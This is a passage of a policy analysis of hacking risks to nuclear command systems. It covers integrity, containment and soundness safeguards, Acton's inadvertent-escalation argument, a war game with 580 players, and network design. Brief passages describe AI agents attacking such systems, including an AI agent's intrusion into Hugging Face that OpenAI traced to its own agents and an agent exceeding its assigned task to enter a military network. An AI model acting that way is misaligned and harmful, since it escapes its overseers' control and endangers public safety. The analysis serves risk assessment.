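Other analysts stress the barriers between a hacker and a nuclear weapon, above all isolation, human authorisation and secrecy. As explained above, isolation is a serious obstacle for an AI agent acting alone. It protects less against a state that can recruit an insider or tamper with equipment before delivery. Many American nuclear command systems also carry conventional military traffic, so not all of them can be isolated.

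Human authorisation works mainly against false orders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, divides the safeguards that nuclear states have developed into three types:

- **Integrity:** forces act only on genuine orders, which they check by cryptographic means.
- **Containment:** one compromised part of the system can reach only a limited share of the forces, and the parts don't all have the same flaw.
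- **Soundness:** more than one party has to agree to use the forces, or the people who receive an order can refuse it on narrow grounds, such as illegality.

An intruder who wanted to cause a launch would have to defeat several of these at once, and none of the tests comes close to showing that a model could. The test results are most worrying for containment. If a modernised system used the same commercial software in many places, one zero-day might affect all of them, and models are good at finding zero-days in common software. It is not publicly known whether any country's new system will have this weakness.

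The United States and China have agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons, though *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk discussion, calls this only a starting point. The agreement limits what governments hand over to their own AI systems, but it doesn't keep out intruders. Human authorisation also gives less protection against false warnings and doesn't help an order get through a broken network.

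Secrecy also gives real protection. Liu and colleagues' best agent exploited about twice as many flaws in web applications when it had more concrete hints, and nuclear command systems are presumably much harder to learn about than those applications. But secrecy also keeps friendly researchers from finding flaws, and GAO's review of US weapon systems shows that secret systems can still have serious ones. A spy who stole the right documents could remove some of the protection.

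All three protections look weaker when AI assists a state's own hackers. They already have the intelligence sources, patience and knowledge of the target that a model lacks. They could give the model the tasks it does well, check its results, and make the delicate decisions themselves. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that Mythos is close to the best human experts at finding flaws and writing exploits. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that AI will improve zero-day discovery for skilled groups that can adapt models or build their own.

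Even so, faster programming would shorten only part of such an operation. Recruiting an insider, or waiting for a supplier to deliver equipment, would take about as long as before. In an invented example, an operation against NC3 takes five years, including 1.5 years spent finding flaws and writing code. If AI made that part ten times faster, the whole operation would still take 3.65 years (3.5 + 0.15). AI could also speed up other work, such as sorting stolen documents, so the real saving might be larger. It might also let a state with one skilled team pursue several targets at once.

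An AI agent acting alone therefore seems very unlikely to gain secret and reliable control of NC3. This is an inference from what such an operation would need, since nobody has published a test, and it applies to the models of late 2026. State hackers who use AI are a more serious concern, because AI probably makes them better able to spy on NC3's suppliers and supporting networks, and perhaps to disrupt part of the system. Covert control would still be very hard even for them. If so, Fraise is right that AI makes the gamble worse, but the tests can't show by how much.

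## What a partial or suspected intrusion into nuclear command could do

An intruder can make the use of a nuclear weapon more likely without controlling one, which is part of why Fraise expects hacking to worsen the gamble of deterrence. Cutting a communication link could leave leaders unsure whether they can still retaliate. False data could make an attack appear to be under way, or hide a real one. Even an intrusion that changes nothing could affect a decision if somebody discovers it during a crisis. A fault that people mistake for an intrusion, like the one that cut off 50 American missiles in 2010, could do the same.

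### Spying that looks like an attack

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) explains how this could lead to nuclear war. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is mainly concerned with inadvertent escalation, in which military operations or threats unintentionally make a conflict worse. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them first. Acton thinks it would be more likely to use a few to frighten its opponent into backing down than to try to disarm the opponent completely.

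Hacking adds to this danger because a government that finds an intruder in its network will often struggle to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Most cyberattacks require preparation inside the target's network, and that preparation often looks the same as spying. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) discuss this problem in a possible crisis between the United States and China.

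Analysts can examine malicious software to find out what it does, but this may take more time than leaders have. Even if the software can only spy, the intruder could install destructive software through the same vulnerability until the owner fixes it.

Governments also have defensive reasons to spy on each other's nuclear forces, especially in a crisis, when they most want to know whether the other side is preparing to launch. Getting caught would be most dangerous then. Acton points out that a country usually can't tell whether it has hidden its missiles from a satellite, but if it finds an intruder in its command network, it knows that some of its defences have failed.

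### Shared systems, mistaken blame and false alarms

Entanglement, the sharing of systems by nuclear and conventional forces, could also make an ordinary military operation look like a nuclear threat. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, describes how each side in a conventional war might attack the other's command systems to gain an advantage. If those systems also serve nuclear forces, the attacks would weaken nuclear command too, and the victim might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was the real target. China seems particularly concerned about hacking of shared systems, according to Acton (2018).

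If the United States wrongly concluded during a war that Russia was hacking its early-warning system, it might take the supposed hack as a sign that a nuclear attack was coming, because American missile defences rely on data from that system. American policy in 2018 explicitly allowed a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

A government might also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

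A government can suspect an intrusion when there hasn't been one. If it thinks it would probably fail to detect a skilled attack, finding no evidence of one won't reassure it much. Acton notes that operators might also be tempted to blame hackers for a breakdown that was their own fault.

Fear of hacking could also lead countries to take risky precautions in peacetime. They might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of their weapons, in case hackers used the locks against them. They might also adopt predelegation, which authorises lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with their leaders. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that a country might build more missiles or aircraft as a hedge, which rivals could see as aggressive.

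Acton's argument is plausible at each step, but few public cases exist to test it against. The 1998 hack shows that officials can blame the wrong country, though Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the mistake didn't start a war. Acton doubts that hackers could permanently disable a country's nuclear forces, and thinks they could delay a launch at best. But a government could still act on an exaggerated fear.

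### A war game with 580 players

Nobody can run an experiment on a real nuclear crisis, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a war game. They ran it between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams, and tested three hypotheses:

- **Fear:** a country that knows its nuclear command is vulnerable will strike first or take risky precautions.
- **Restraint:** uncertainty about what hacking can do will make a country more cautious.
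- **Overconfidence:** a country that thinks it can disable its opponent's nuclear command will become more aggressive.

Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of an invented country with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the milder scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the region. In the more severe one, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, and the players answered surveys about their reasons.

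The researchers decided at random whether each team had an exploit against its neighbour's nuclear command, and whether the team had a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbour had an exploit against it. A team could have either, both or neither. The handouts described the two in almost the same words. Either attack had a "high probability of success" and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

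#### What the players did

In the milder crisis, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves. Cyberattacks on military targets appeared in 40% of the plans and cyberattacks on civilian targets in 30%. A third of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert, and none used nuclear weapons.

In the severe crisis, 85% of the teams planned air attacks, 78% planned naval attacks and 37% invaded the neighbour in return. The share that put nuclear forces on alert rose to 81%, and 9% used nuclear weapons.

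| What the team had | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used its exploit, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | 0% |

Only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons. Judging from the percentages, about eight of the 50 teams with an exploit did so in the severe crisis, and none of the 47 without one. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all eight teams had it would be only about 0.4%. The differences in nuclear alerts during the milder crisis are small enough to be due to chance, as is the gap between 21% and 11%.

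Players most often said they used the exploit to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it would be less escalatory than other options. But players often used it as part of a larger attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces, known as a counterforce campaign. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described such a campaign in their plans. Of these, 20 relied on hacking nuclear command, 19 combined the hack with other military action, and only four planned military action without it.

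Vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious about nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% said it restrained their nuclear use in the milder crisis, and 48% said so in the severe one. Some doubted that their weapons would work. No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

Some vulnerable teams, however, took dangerous precautions. They gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or planned to automate nuclear launches. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command. Under those orders, a commander who mistook a breakdown for a hack might start a nuclear war.

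The results therefore fit the overconfidence hypothesis best. The restraint hypothesis held for vulnerable teams' decisions about nuclear weapons, but not for hacking in the severe crisis, when almost all the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability attacked anyway. The fear hypothesis was wrong about striking first but partly right about risky precautions.

### What the war game can and cannot show

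Relying on the exploit is not strong evidence of overconfidence, because the handout told players it would probably work, which made relying on it reasonable. Better evidence is that just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still planned to hack the neighbour's nuclear command in the severe crisis. Many vulnerable teams also planned to fix their vulnerability, although the handout said it was unclear how to do so.

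Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit in their game very powerful. They acknowledge that a real one is unlikely to work as well unless the target has a highly centralised command system with few backups. The game therefore shows how people might behave if they believed they had such an exploit, not how likely they are to get one.

The players weren't a random sample of people who make nuclear decisions. About 71% were American, and the list of other nationalities doesn't include Russia or China. Most were senior professionals, but only 16% reported nuclear expertise. Because players were randomly assigned to the four groups, comparisons between the groups are fairly trustworthy, at least for people like these, but the 9% rate of nuclear use isn't a forecast of what real leaders would do.

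The stakes were also much lower than in a real crisis. Players might be more reckless when nobody can die, or more careful because they know researchers will read their plans. The game took about three hours, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves. Schneider and colleagues used two equally strong countries, so the results may not apply when one country is much weaker.

War games do have advantages over surveys. In one comparison, 97.5% of people who played an online version of the game answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who received the same material as a survey. Group discussion also resembles how cabinets make decisions, and it can produce ideas the researchers might not have thought to ask about.

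The game's main limitation for this topic is that it didn't test most of what worries Acton. Players knew which side had an exploit and what the exploit would do, so they didn't have to interpret unexplained malicious software, a lost connection or false data. The vulnerable teams' caution is therefore only weak evidence of how leaders would react to discovering an intruder.

### How the design of a network changes the danger

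Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that earlier work paid too little attention to how nuclear networks are built. She distinguishes deliberate nuclear use, which is part of a country's strategy, from inadvertent use, which grows out of a conventional war, and accidental use, which nobody has chosen. Her hypotheses link each of these to a type of network:

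| Network design | Shared with conventional forces | Separate from conventional forces |
|---|---|---|
| A few large hubs with few connections | Highest risk of inadvertent use | Highest risk of deliberate use |
| Many small hubs with many connections | Highest risk of accidental use | Most resistant to hacking, but slow and expensive |

A centralised network is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who disables one hub may disable much of the system. If the network serves only nuclear forces, the attacker can also be fairly sure what the attack will do, which makes a first strike more tempting. Spreading the network out removes much of that certainty but makes the system more complicated, so an attack may have effects that neither side expected.

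Schneider considers attacks that insert false data the most dangerous kind, because they are harmful and relatively likely. Faking one sensor's readings would probably achieve little, since modern warning systems can compare many sensors and discard data that doesn't fit. The greater danger is at the centres that combine the data, where operators may not fully understand the software. Even a small manipulation there could lead them to distrust everything they see. Attacks on command centres could have even worse effects, but Schneider thinks they would be much harder to carry out.

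Schneider bases these hypotheses on network theory and doesn't test them on a real nuclear system. They suggest that countries can reduce the danger without making their networks impossible to hack. Backup hubs and different kinds of equipment would make an attacker less certain of success. The war game gives this idea some support, because the teams that thought they could disable the enemy were the most aggressive.

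### Why uncertainty may bring restraint

Other researchers doubt that hacking makes crises more violent. Schneider reviews studies of past cyberattacks, conventional wars, war games and surveys, and finds that cyber operations don't correlate with more violent crises. Cyber operations may calm some crises by giving leaders an option short of force.

The researchers offer several reasons. Most cyberattacks do little physical damage, and they seem to provoke weaker emotions than more visible uses of force. A working exploit is hard to create and maintain, which makes it an awkward way to threaten someone. Civilian and military networks also depend on each other, so an attacker might harm its own interests. People have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

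This is good evidence that most hacking doesn't lead to war, but weaker evidence about nuclear command, because very few of the known cases involved it. Leaders may tolerate an attack on a company or a power grid but react differently to one that seems to threaten their ability to retaliate. Disasters could also be rare enough that even a long record wouldn't include one.

### More intruders and less time

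Acton's essay and the war game predate capable AI agents, so applying them to AI requires some inference. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a research and policy organisation, reported on a discussion of AI and cyber risk. Participants thought that even short-lived autonomy might speed up attacks and make sophisticated ones cheaper. They also expected new problems with control, escalation and attribution (working out who is responsible).

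If attacks became cheaper, there would probably be more intruders, which would make attribution harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country in a crisis has a 30% chance of finding an intrusion by its main opponent and a 2% chance of finding one by each of the other capable groups. With five other groups, the opponent would account for 75% of the intrusions the country could expect to find (0.3 ÷ 0.4). With 30, the opponent's share would fall to 33% (0.3 ÷ 0.9). A government that kept assuming its opponent was responsible would then usually be wrong. But if leaders understood this, they might become slower to blame anyone.

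Faster intrusions would leave defenders less time to work out what an intruder is doing. AI might speed up their investigations too, but attribution can be slow even for the people running the agents. OpenAI took a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A government in a nuclear crisis might have to decide much sooner.

Governments might also delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI as the time available for decisions shrinks, a possibility raised in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Some teams in the war game planned to automate launches for a different reason, to protect their ability to retaliate. An intruder could therefore weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons without gaining access to them.

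Acton recommends that only a president or prime minister be allowed to approve hacking of another country's nuclear systems, including systems that also serve conventional forces. He also suggests that countries agree not to hack each other's nuclear systems. Such an agreement would be difficult to verify, but the risk of discovery and retaliation might discourage cheating. These measures would help most with operations that governments plan, and less with criminals or an AI agent that goes beyond its assigned task and enters a military network.
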